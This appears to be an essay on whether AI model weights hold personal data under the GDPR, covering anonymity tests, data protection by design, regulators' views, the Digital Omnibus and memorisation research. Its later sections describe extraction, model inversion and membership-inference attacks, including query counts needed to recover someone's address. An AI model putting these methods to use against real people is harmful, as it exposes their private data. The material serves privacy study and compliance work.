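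Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, faced the same difficulty. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) invited views on language models and defined memorisation broadly enough to include passages that a model reproduces in substance but not word for word. The BfDI wrote that complete anonymisation is generally not reliably possible, given the amount of training data. It also asked whether every prompt processes the personal data in the weights, even if the answer is not about anyone. If so, the company would be processing Anna's data each time a customer asked how to descale a machine.

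Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) presented the results for the BfDI in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. Of 30 submissions, a sixth held that language models are never anonymous, a sixth that they always are, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment of each case. More than half of the submissions came from business, so the split doesn't measure expert opinion. The answers about attack tests are more informative. A third of these answers described the remaining risk as extremely low, but 28% held that the tests reveal little about anonymity, and another 28% that no tool finds every risk.

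D64 (2025), a German civil-society association, concludes that because providers cannot verifiably show that people are unidentifiable, regulators should treat their models as processing personal data, with all the legal consequences. Bitkom, an industry association, instead stresses in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that models are not databases and that training is meant to capture patterns.

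For a large language model trained on scraped text, D64's presumption and the EDPB's test will probably lead to the same result. The developer would have to show an insignificant likelihood for each of perhaps hundreds of millions of people, most of whom it cannot name. One public body told the BfDI that it treats language models as non-anonymous on principle because the conditions for anonymity are hardly realistic. The two approaches differ more for small models with a narrow task. A program that only sorts tickets into "leak", "electrical fault" and "delivery" might well pass the EDPB's test, but a blanket presumption would deny its developer the chance to show this.

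### Different answers in different countries

Regulators must take the "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, but they make the decisions, and their earlier positions differed. Hamburg's HmbBfDI and Denmark's Datatilsynet had both held that a model contains no personal data, and only the HmbBfDI has clearly moved to the EDPB's test. The CNIL's exemption for well-protected systems has no direct counterpart in the opinion, whose anonymity test concerns models.

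National law adds to the differences. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bans the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. An unlawfully trained model that still contains personal data might therefore be unusable in Italy, while a regulator elsewhere weighs the interests and allows it. The GDPR reduces this problem for big developers by giving companies that operate in several countries one lead authority, often Ireland's. It does less for the many smaller organisations that deploy their models, each of which may answer to its own national regulator.

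Britain has its own version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commission, published expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026, covering five topics, including "models and personal data". Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that British and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail, required documentation and the treatment of sensitive data such as health records.

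### Where this leaves Article 25

If a model fails the anonymity test, the GDPR applies to it, and its controller must comply with Article 25 for the weights as well as for the data around them. Failing the test is not itself a breach. The EDPB says almost nothing about what compliance involves for the weights. In paragraph 17 of its opinion, it lists data protection by design among the provisions it does not analyse, though it calls it "an essential safeguard" that regulators should assess. Its general guidelines on Article 25 predate ChatGPT.

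Much of the evidence that a model is anonymous would also be useful under Article 25, because choosing sources carefully and filtering the data are design measures whether or not they make the model anonymous. But Article 25 takes account of what a safeguard costs the developer, and the anonymity test does not. A developer that relies entirely on anonymity may also have no procedure for answering Anna's request if the model turns out not to be anonymous.

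Regulators do discuss design with developers directly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which had requested the opinion, dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and most of these contacts ended in recommendations. Its report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, describes this supervision as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and intended to get data protection by design and default into products at the earliest stage. The report's observations on AI have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for anonymity.

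The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, connects memorisation to design more explicitly. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108+, requires controllers to examine the likely impact of processing before it starts and to design the processing to prevent or minimise interference with people's rights. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, apply this to memorisation and extraction in the model as well as risks from the system around it. The assessment has to continue after launch because a language model's answers vary and some leaks appear only in use. Under the draft, carrying out a risk assessment does not by itself make processing legitimate. If safeguards cannot reduce the risks adequately, the controller may have to restrict, redesign or abandon the system.

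## The view that models trained on personal data cannot yet comply

If most large language models fail the EDPB's anonymity test, as seems likely, their controllers must honour people's rights over the weights. Some lawyers and campaigners, and at least one regulator, doubt that anyone can currently do so. People on both sides tend to treat three claims as one: that weights are personal data, that the rights of access, correction and erasure therefore apply to weights, and that no available design can satisfy those rights. Someone can accept that the rights apply and still think a well-designed system could satisfy them.

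### Models as pseudonymised data

The legal argument is older than ChatGPT. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) looked at prediction models that companies had begun to rent out or sell instead of raw data. This trade seemed to avoid most of data protection law because the buyer got a model and no records.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a table $B$ of its patients, and someone else has a table $A$ that covers some of the same people. In model inversion, the holder of $A$ uses the model to recover some columns of $B$ for the people in both tables. The results contain errors, but they are more accurate for people in the training data than for anyone else. Membership inference reveals only whether a person was in $B$, but here that means whether they were a patient at the hospital, which may be all an employer wants to know.

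Researchers had already tried such attacks. One team worked out patients' genetic markers using some demographic information and a model that selects doses of an anticoagulant. Some critics did not consider this a breach of privacy. Another team reconstructed faces from face-recognition systems well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy. Veale and colleagues knew of no documented attack outside research.

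They compared an invertible model to pseudonymised data, such as a ticket file that lists Anna only as a number. The model corresponds to the coded file, and table $A$ corresponds to the key. The coffee-machine company has both, since it kept the tickets it used to train its adapter. If two organisations hold the model and the table separately, the model may still be personal data, because under the *Breyer* ruling one organisation doesn't have to hold all the information needed to identify someone.

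The analogy is imperfect, because the key to a pseudonymised file restores every row, whereas inversion recovers some facts about some people. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, makes the same comparison for language models, with the prompt as the key. It concludes that a model contains only the small amount of personal data that occurred often enough in training to be memorised, and that the likelihood of anyone using the key depends on the application. Even under this analogy, therefore, each case must be judged on evidence.

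Veale and colleagues also considered what would follow if such models were personal data. A company that acquired a model might have to publish where the model came from, which they thought would be very useful. It might also have to retire old models, just as it deletes old records. Article 25 would give it a further reason to make models resistant to inversion, and might oblige it to avoid overfitting.

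The right to object causes the most trouble. If every query counts as processing the data of everyone in the model, one objection from Anna could stop the company using the model for anybody. They called this reading possible but "highly problematic" and probably disproportionate. The BfDI later raised the question of whether every query counts this way in its consultation.

They didn't recommend building policy on any of this. A person might have good reasons to want her data out of a model that nobody can invert, and it seemed arbitrary to them for her rights to depend on a security flaw. She would also struggle to prove the flaw exists, because she seldom has the second table that an attack requires.

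### From memorisation to a duty for every holder

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, extended the argument to language models. They wrote for engineers, many of whom they thought unaware of their legal position. Their argument has five steps:

1. Language models memorise part of their training text. Estimates of the verbatim share run from 0.1% to 10%, and text scraped from the web contains personal data.
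2. The format in which a file stores information is irrelevant to its legal status.
3. If someone can retrieve personal data from a model by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is itself personal data.
4. The GDPR counts almost anything done to personal data as processing. That includes training, storing, uploading, downloading, fine-tuning and sharing such a model.
5. Processing requires a legal basis, and the controller owes people their rights and must comply with Article 25.

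The argument is weakest between its first and third steps. A training set can contain personal data, and a model can memorise part of that set, without the model memorising any personal data. A model that memorises 1% of its training text might have memorised only software licences, Bible verses and famous speeches. With so many people in the training set, though, it would be surprising if the model had memorised no personal data. Nolte and colleagues are careful about this in places, writing that "some" language models are personal data and that each case depends on the effort needed to retrieve the data.

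Nolte and colleagues also ran an experiment on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They then used an editing method called MEMIT to change the weights so that it answered "Macron", while its answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. This is better evidence than a correct answer alone, because it shows that changing the weights can alter one association about a person and leave an unrelated fact intact. However, a differently worded question about the president still produced "Trump", so the edit had not removed the fact. The president is also a very easy case. Nolte and colleagues chose a public figure to avoid exposing anyone less well known, so the result can't establish that a model stores anything about Anna.

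Supporters of this view reject the Danish comparison of a model with a statistical report, arguing that nobody can query a report with a person's name and get personal data back.

The fourth step has the widest consequences, because each party that passes a model on becomes responsible for its own processing. The firm that trained the coffee-machine company's base model would need a legal basis for the training and another for publishing the weights. If the company downloads those weights, it needs a legal basis for doing so and for the fine-tuning, and Anna can ask it about a model that it didn't train. Giving the combined model to a sister company is also processing. If the company has no legal basis for that transfer and someone then inverts the model, Nolte and colleagues expect the transfer to count as both a data breach and a violation of the GDPR's security principle.

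Universities are not exempt from the GDPR. Nolte and colleagues count at least 35 GDPR fines against them, and some penalties against individual researchers. An employer is normally the controller for what its staff do, but a researcher may personally be a controller because academics have unusual freedom to choose their data and methods.

They conclude that Article 25 requires developers to make models resistant to extraction and membership inference. They do not conclude that this is impossible, and they suggest that some providers may not need to remove anyone's data from the weights if those providers filter users' prompts and the model's answers.

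### Rights that exist on paper

Ruschemeier is more pessimistic in *Generative AI and Data Protection*. She accepts that training can produce an anonymous model, for instance with differential privacy, but doubts that the popular language models are anonymous. She writes that for these models the rights to correction and erasure "exist on paper, but become unenforceable in practice". People seldom know that they are in the training data, and the developer can't identify them to tell them. A model may also still be able to produce the contents of a text that has been deleted from its training set.

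The GDPR excuses a controller from informing people individually if this would take disproportionate effort. Ruschemeier doubts that a developer can rely on this exception if it knew before building the model that it could not handle individual requests. Her point matters for Article 25 because choosing a method that leaves no way to remove anyone's data is a design decision, and the developer's later inability to remove it results from that decision.

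Others have reached similar conclusions about the rights. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a person who removes her details from the web but finds that a model still gives them out. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue that memorisation needs a legal justification even if nobody extracts the data, and find it unclear how anyone could fully exercise their rights against a model's weights. Even *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026), which sets out how developers should build in data protection at each stage, acknowledges that compliance may sometimes remain partial.

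Malta's regulator, the IDPC, comes closest to officially endorsing this view. Its *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* describes data used in training as "irrevocably embedded" in the model and says that this "fundamentally undermines" the right to erasure. However, its practical advice was only that users who did not want their data used for training should object through Meta's forms.

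The campaign group noyb, which brings data protection cases across Europe, begins its argument with accuracy. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes its lawyer Maartje de Graaf as saying that a system that cannot produce accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". The group can tolerate errors in a student's homework, but not in statements about people. Taken literally, this restricts only how the model is used. A chatbot that reliably declined to discuss private individuals would largely meet this demand, although its provider would still have to tell them what data it holds about them.

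In 2025, in its dispute with Meta over training on Facebook and Instagram posts, noyb argued that Meta could hardly recall or update a model once people had downloaded it. It also argued that Meta would have to delete the whole model if it had mixed unlawfully used European data with the rest of the training data. Yet in a pending case about a false murder accusation, noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune its model, which assumes that a technical remedy is worthwhile.

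### Who holds which claim

| | Weights can be personal data | The rights reach the weights | No available design satisfies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, in 2024 | No | No | Does not arise |
| Veale and colleagues | Yes, if the model is open to attack | Yes, with some unworkable results | Not claimed, though in 2018 they found erasure rarely possible |
| Nolte and colleagues | Yes, for some language models | Yes | No; filters may be enough for some providers |
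| KC and colleagues | Yes, if the data is obtainable | Yes, but it is unclear how | Left open |
| Ruschemeier | Yes, unless training made the data anonymous | Yes | Largely yes, for big models trained on scraped text |
| IDPC | Implied | Yes | Yes for erasure, at present |
| noyb | Implied | Yes | Yes for the chatbots of 2024, but it also seeks technical fixes |

The pessimists in the table are writing about large models trained on scraped or social-media text, with the methods available when they wrote. None of them claims that compliance is permanently impossible for every model.

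A model can also contain personal data without every GDPR right applying to it. Under Article 11, a controller that cannot identify the people in its data need not collect more information just to comply with the GDPR, and most of the rights then do not apply unless the person provides the information needed to identify them. Anna can do this because she knows her name, her address and roughly what she wrote. It is harder for someone who does not know which of his old forum posts were used to train a base model.

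### Would most large models be unlawful?

Critics of this view object that if every large model contains personal data and the rights cannot be honoured in any of them, most general-purpose models on the market are unlawful. If 10,000 companies download the same open model, Anna would have to write to 10,000 controllers, hardly any of which will have heard of her. Each company would also have to check how the developer trained the model, which would take considerable effort, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*

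There are fewer controllers than the objection suggests. The GDPR does not apply to someone who runs a model at home for purely private purposes. Ruschemeier argues that people who only type questions into a chatbot are not controllers either, because they cannot influence the training or delete anything. VISCHER adds that training and use are separate activities with different controllers, so developers and their customers are not automatically responsible for each other's violations. Every business that runs its own copy of a model for its own purposes is still a controller, including the coffee-machine company.

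Training a model is also not unlawful merely because its weights are personal data, since companies process personal data lawfully all the time. Critics would still have to show that people's rights cannot be met and explain why that failure makes the whole activity unlawful. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) gives such a reason in a letter to Meta, arguing that a company that seems unable to comply with people's rights can hardly rely on its legitimate interests as a legal basis for training. This is a serious argument, but courts and regulators weigh interests case by case and give some weight to partial safeguards.

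Developers have so far had little to fear from enforcement. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, but according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

Defenders of the strict view answer first that difficulty is no exemption. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) states that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, this sentence could have far-reaching consequences. Nolte and colleagues likewise argue that a law's scope doesn't narrow because its consequences are difficult in practice. They are right about scope, and difficulty cannot remove the duty under Article 25. But it does affect how much the article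 requires, because the article allows for cost and the state of the art.

Another answer is to build narrower models, since a model trained without any personal data falls outside the GDPR. The coffee-machine company could get most of what it needs by fine-tuning on manuals and invented complaints. This would keep personal data out of the adapter, but it would not remove any from the base model. A general-purpose model that contained no facts about any living person would be a strange product, because it could not name a head of government.

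Developers could also license data or ask people for consent to use theirs. noyb estimates that consent from 10% of Meta's users, about 40 million people by its figure of roughly 400 million users, would be enough to learn Europe's languages. Ruschemeier also mentions donated data, and doubts that saving money can be a legitimate interest that justifies scraping instead. She admits that none of these sources would match the breadth of the open web.

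Consent does more to establish a legal basis for training than to solve the problem of erasure. Any of those 40 million people could withdraw consent next year and request erasure, and the developer would still have to remove their data from the trained weights. Their posts also mention friends, colleagues and former spouses who never consented. Filtering out names and personal details before training helps with both problems, but only for the details the filter catches.

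## What counts as compliance when no safeguard is complete

A filter that strips names from the coffee-machine company's tickets before fine-tuning will miss some of them. Whether a company that uses one has complied depends on what kind of duty Article 25 creates. Lawyers in continental Europe distinguish duties of result, such as a removal firm's duty to deliver a piano, from duties of effort, such as a surgeon's duty to operate competently without promising a cure. Article 25(1) requires the controller to implement the data-protection principles "in an effective manner", which suggests a duty of result, but the controller chooses its measures in light of their cost and the state of the art, which suggests a duty of effort.

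### How the EDPB reads the duty

In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB leans towards a duty of result, putting effectiveness "at the heart" of data protection by design. To show that a measure works, a controller can use an indicator, such as a falling number of complaints, or explain why it judged the measure effective.

Suppose the company's engineers type the first half of each ticket into the assistant and find that it completes the addresses of 40 of the 30,000 customers. They clean the data, train the adapter again and repeat the test, and the number falls to three. The indicator has improved by more than 90%, which would probably satisfy someone who sees Article 25 as a duty of effort. If it is a duty of result, the company's own test results show that three customers still lack effective protection.

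The EDPB's guidelines let controllers count money, staff and time when they choose between measures. Controllers don't have to spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is also effective. But they can't use cost as a reason to go without measures, and the processing must respect the principles "independent of cost". The company may therefore skip a €200,000 project if a €5,000 clean-up of the tickets works, but it can't reject both as too expensive and train on the tickets as they are. AI developers usually face a harder case, in which the expensive measure protects more people than the cheap one and neither protects everybody. The EDPB doesn't say how effective the cheap measure has to be.

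The EDPB places the state of the art on a scale taken from a 1978 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It lies between the generally accepted rules of technology, at the bottom, and current scientific research, at the top. It is the technology on the market that achieves the objective most effectively. A method for removing a person's data from a model's weights that exists only as a researcher's code is therefore not yet state of the art. Once a supplier sells a working version, a controller that ignores it may fall out of compliance even if the controller has changed nothing.

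Even the best product on the market may be inadequate. The EDPB warns that using a privacy-enhancing technology does not alone satisfy Article 25, because the controller must still check that it works in the processing at hand. It also says that systems predating the GDPR carry the same duties as new ones and, if nobody can change them so that they comply, "cannot be used to process personal data". This rule would amount to a ban on any base model whose weights nobody can correct.

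One item in the guidelines bears directly on memorisation, although the EDPB wrote it with ordinary storage in mind. Under storage limitation, controllers should make sure that nobody can recover deleted data, and should test whether recovery is possible. If the company deletes Anna's tickets from its helpdesk but the adapter can still complete them, the deletion has failed this test. The engineers need the original tickets to recognise a match, so they have to run the test before they delete the text or keep some protected means of comparison. The EDPB describes its lists of such items as neither exhaustive nor binding, so a company that never ran the test has not automatically broken the law, but it would have little evidence to give a regulator who asked whether the deletion had worked.

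### The stolen tax records

Article 25(1) also requires controllers to consider risks "of varying likelihood and severity". One argument is that if the duty varies with the risk, the law must allow some risk to remain. The best authority for this reading is an EU Court of Justice ruling on the 2019 hack of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, after which data on more than six million people appeared on the internet. One of those people sued for compensation, and a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice whether the breach itself proved that the agency's security had been inadequate.

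The Court of Justice held in December 2023, in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), that a data breach does not by itself prove that the controller's safeguards were inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risks and does not claim to eliminate them. It also lets controllers show that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved they were not. But the controller bears the burden of proof, and a judge must examine the measures and how well they matched the actual risks.

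The ruling concerns Article 24, on the controller's general responsibility, and Article 32, on security. Article 25 uses the same phrase, "appropriate technical and organisational measures", and much the same list of factors, so the same reasoning probably applies. If a stranger spends a week attacking the assistant and gets Anna's address using an unpublished method, the leak alone would not prove a breach of Article 25.

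The comparison is weaker if the assistant discloses her address unprompted to a customer who asked about descaling. In that case the company's own system has disclosed the data in ordinary use, without an intruder defeating a safeguard. The ruling helps even less with erasure. A security measure can be reasonably good without being perfect, but Article 17(1) requires the controller to erase the data and does not list factors, such as cost, that would limit that duty.

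If the company cannot remove Anna's data from the adapter after a valid request, it may separately breach Article 17, the right to erasure. Whether it also breached Article 25 depends on earlier decisions, such as whether it put names in the training file without needing them and whether it kept the means to retrain the adapter. A breach of Article 25 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice that for breaches of the data protection principles or of people's rights.

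The wording of Article 25(1) fits this separation. It requires measures "designed to implement" the principles, which describes what a controller builds and maintains rather than everything that later goes wrong. On the most defensible reading, this is a demanding duty of effort. The measures must work and the controller must prove it with tests, but a few remaining failures do not by themselves show a breach. The EDPB's guidelines are stricter in places, but they do not bind the courts.

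### Technical impossibility

The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which the national regulators formed in 2023 to coordinate their investigations of OpenAI, rejected technical impossibility as an excuse. It relied on Article 25(1), which already applies when a controller decides how it will process data. On this reasoning, as in Ruschemeier's argument, a developer's inability to correct its model results from its own design decision.

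The taskforce was more accommodating about scraped training data. It accepted that a developer can hardly examine such large quantities item by item, and suggested leaving out certain sources, such as public social media profiles, filtering out sensitive data, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. None of these measures catches everything, but the taskforce thought they could contribute to compliance and left it to OpenAI to prove that they were effective.

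The taskforce was less flexible on accuracy. It said that telling users ChatGPT's answers may be wrong is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. These preliminary findings were what the national regulators could agree on while their investigations were still running. They rule out the defence that nothing could be done, but do not settle how much a developer must do to comply.

### Putting weights on the open internet

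Article 25(2), on defaults, is worded more strictly. It does not mention cost or the state of the art, although the EDPB considers both for default settings too. It also requires that personal data not become accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download the weights. If the model fails the anonymity test, the developer has made personal data accessible in this way.

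The EDPB says that people should have an opportunity to intervene before their data goes on the open internet, for instance through a request for consent or a privacy setting. What form this takes can depend on the legal basis. Its advice concerns websites and search engines and does not mention model weights, so a developer has several possible replies:

- **The data was public already.** Much of the training text comes from the open web. But the EDPB holds that publication by one controller does not free another to use the data as it likes, and that further publication can spread data more widely than anyone intended. Anna can delete her old forum post. She can't delete it from a model on 10,000 hard drives.
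- **Open release is a purpose, not a default.** The developer chose to publish, so no preselected setting is involved. This reads "default" narrowly, whereas the EDPB includes the processing options built into a system. Article 25(2) also makes its exception for the individual's intervention, and the developer's plans are not hers.
- **Hardly anyone can get at the data.** This reply is better. If personal data comes out only after an expert attack on the weights, it is doubtful that an indefinite number of people have access to it. But the position changes once somebody publishes the attack as a script, and by then the developer can't recall the file.

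Like an openly released model, a public chatbot reaches an indefinite number of people, but its operator can add a filter the day after a leak or switch the service off. The developer of an open model has no such control over other people's copies, even though Article 25(1) requires protection for as long as the processing lasts. The developer therefore has to put nearly all of its protection in place before release.

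In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice took a strict view of pre-publication measures. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

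The court held that the operator was a controller for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publishing advertisements, the operator had to identify those containing sensitive data and check whether the advertiser was the person whose data they contained. If not, it had to refuse publication unless the advertiser could show that this person had given explicit consent or that another exception applied. The court based these duties on the accountability principle and Articles 24 to 26. Article 32 also required the operator to take security measures against such advertisements being copied to other sites.

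*Russmedia* does not decide the case of open weights. An employee or a program can read an advertisement before it goes online, but nobody can read a file of weights to see whose data it contains. The closest equivalent would be to screen the training data and then try to extract personal data from the finished model before release. The ruling also concerned sensitive data about one identifiable woman, and the court might ask for less where a model may reveal a telephone number. Still, prompt removal did not excuse the operator from checking beforehand, and a developer of open weights cannot promptly remove data after release. The operator's duty to guard against copying is particularly hard to apply to open weights, because they are released for others to copy.

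### What a company has to check before it buys

Article 25 binds controllers but not producers, which leaves a gap in its coverage of ordinary software. If a firm sells a badly designed customer database but never handles its clients' data, the Article 25 duty falls on the clients who bought the database, not on the firm.

The gap is smaller for AI models, because the developer is usually a controller for the personal data used in training. How much smaller depends on whether the weights contain personal data. If they do, the developer has to comply with Article 25 when it stores and distributes them. If they do not, as Hamburg held in 2024, the developer's duty for the model ends with the training, and it is then in much the same position as the seller of the database. Suppliers of fine-tuning software or vector stores that customers run on their own servers may be purely producers in either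 case.

The EDPB tries to close the gap through purchasing. Controllers should not choose suppliers whose systems don't enable them to comply, because they will be held accountable themselves. For the coffee-machine company, which must already look into how the base model was trained, this adds several checks:

- **Evidence of effectiveness.** The EDPB recommends asking suppliers to demonstrate, for example with performance indicators, how their product supports compliance. For a model, that could mean the results of extraction tests and the number of attempts behind them. A statement that the supplier "takes privacy seriously" is no such evidence.
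- **Functions to switch off.** If the provider uses customers' chats to improve its own models, the company needs to know whether it can turn this off and what happens to chats already sent.
- **News of better methods.** The contract should oblige the supplier to report changes in the state of the art that affect its safeguards. A new attack on the base model would be an obvious example.
- **Continuing review.** If the supplier handles data on the company's behalf, the company has to review that work regularly, not only when it signs the contract.
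- **Certification.** Article 25(3) allows an approved certificate to count as evidence of compliance. The company remains responsible for monitoring the processing after it has one.

In one example in the guidelines, an insurance company chooses an AI application and trains it on customer data. The company pseudonymises the data before moving it to the training system, tests the AI during development and again before release, and then reviews its results regularly. The EDPB presents this as good practice, and the coffee-machine company could copy most of it. But the EDPB doesn't discuss the difficult question of whether the trained system might reveal a customer's record.

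Customers also differ in bargaining power. A large bank can ask a model provider for test reports and expect an answer, while a web shop with 15 employees will probably get the standard contract. Article 25 does not set lower requirements for small businesses, so the shop's realistic options are to choose another provider, limit the data it sends to the model, or not use a model at all.

### What regulators have punished

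The Italian authority, the Garante, has found breaches of Article 25(1) in two prominent AI services, and in both the breach concerned children. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Luka said it excluded minors, but it had no effective way to check users' ages. The Garante also found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis and had not informed its users adequately, and it opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model.

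The OpenAI decision, which the Court of Rome has since annulled, had a similar structure. The Garante linked the breach of Article 25 to ChatGPT's lack of age checks, and dealt with the training data under the rules on legal basis and transparency. The annulment makes the decision a weak precedent even on age checks. Neither decision held that a developer breached Article 25 because its model had memorised personal data.

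In an older case that comes closer, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million in November 2022 for breaching Articles 25(1) and 25(2). Outsiders had used Facebook's search and contact-import tools to match telephone numbers with profiles, and data on about 533 million users later appeared online. Although the outsiders had abused tools that worked as designed, the regulator held Meta responsible for the design. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that completes people's addresses. The comparison isn't exact, because Facebook held an orderly database and could limit what its tools returned, which is easier than finding everything a model has memorised.

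### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers may soon change some of these rules. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, contains two provisions on AI and personal data. The first, a new Article 88c, would let companies rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop and operate AI. The second would create an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, asked its members about both provisions in a discussion paper.

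The Council first resisted. Agence Europe, in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, reported that a compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed Article 88c. Six months later the governments accepted its central idea and renumbered it Article 88 bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives a detailed account of the position they adopted on 21 October, which differs from the Commission's proposal in several respects:

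| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interests, without consent | The same |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, which has conditions |
| Leftover sensitive data | Remove it or, if that takes disproportionate effort, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties | Delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
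| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with a separate rule on pseudonymised data |

The row on leftover data is the most relevant to Article 25. The proposed change would add to the GDPR an explicit rule for safeguards that cannot be complete. A developer that finds health data in its training set would have to delete the data or, if it can't, stop the system from revealing them. The Council's condition appears stricter than the Commission's, since a deletion can be very expensive without being impossible. The Council's condition would also give technical impossibility a legal effect that the ChatGPT taskforce had refused to give it.

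The exception covers only sensitive data that the developer did not set out to collect. Anna's address is not sensitive data in this sense, so the exception would not apply to it. A developer would surely argue that if blocking outputs is good enough for a stranger's HIV status, it must be good enough for Anna's address. That argument is persuasive as policy but less secure in law, because an exception to the ban on sensitive data does not by itself limit her right to erasure.

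Campaigners object most to the new legal basis. noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that using personal data for AI would become lawful automatically, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for messages they wrote decades ago. It considers the Council's added safeguards empty because they refer to duties in Articles 21 and 24 that apply anyway. Cornelißen points out, however, that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, so "automatically" is probably too strong. Still, a regulator would find it harder to rule against a developer on that balance once the law named AI training as a legitimate interest. Article 25 would continue to apply, because a legal basis for training doesn't replace the duty to design the training well.

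The governments were divided as well. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Germany's vote is poor evidence that it opposed the AI clause, since noyb counts it among the clause's supporters and Cornelißen attributes the vote mainly to worries about trade secrets.

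None of this becomes law until the European Parliament has adopted its own position and negotiated with the Council. The two members in charge disagree. According to Ströbele Romero, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right EPP, wants real deregulation. In October 2026 they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. At an earlier hearing, covered in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, Kaljurand said that allowing AI systems to process sensitive data to detect bias would end the GDPR's technological neutrality. The Parliament planned to settle its position in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that disagreements within the EPP have since paused the talks.

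## How much personal data can be recovered from model weights

The EDPB's anonymity test and the dispute over open weights both depend on how often a model reproduces its training data. Researchers have been measuring this in large language models since 2020. Their figures for personal data range from almost nothing to one e-mail address in five, because they test different models and count different things.

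### Ways of measuring

The usual test is for verbatim extraction. The tester takes a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, gives the model the first half and checks whether the model reproduces the second half exactly. Most testers use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer.

Approximate extraction also counts outputs that differ from the original text by up to a set number of characters or words. This suits personal data because a stranger could still work out where Anna lives from an answer that misspells her address as "Lindenwg 14", even though that answer fails the verbatim test.

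Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate how likely the model is to produce the target. If the prompt is the first $a$ tokens of a passage $z$ and the target is the next $k$, the probability is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

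In one example, the greedy test missed a passage because the model ranked a single correct token second. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

Membership inference takes a complete record and guesses whether the model was trained on it, without recovering any text. The simplest method calculates the model's loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below a cutoff, since models tend to predict text slightly better when they have been trained on it.

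### A thousand queries about Anna

The chance of extraction grows with repeated attempts, which is how a 0.1% chance per query became a 63% chance of getting Anna's address in 1,000 queries. If each query has probability $p_z$ of yielding the target, $n$ independent queries yield it at least once with probability $1 - (1 - p_z)^n$. Hayes and colleagues solve this formula for the number of queries an attacker needs. At $p_z = 0.001$, an attacker needs 693 queries for an even chance and 2,995 for a 95% chance. If the provider allows only 100 queries, the chance falls to about 10%, which is why Hayes and colleagues mention rate limits as a possible safeguard. They do not say what level of risk is acceptable, because that depends on the information. An attacker may also be able to check a result elsewhere, for instance by ringing a telephone number.

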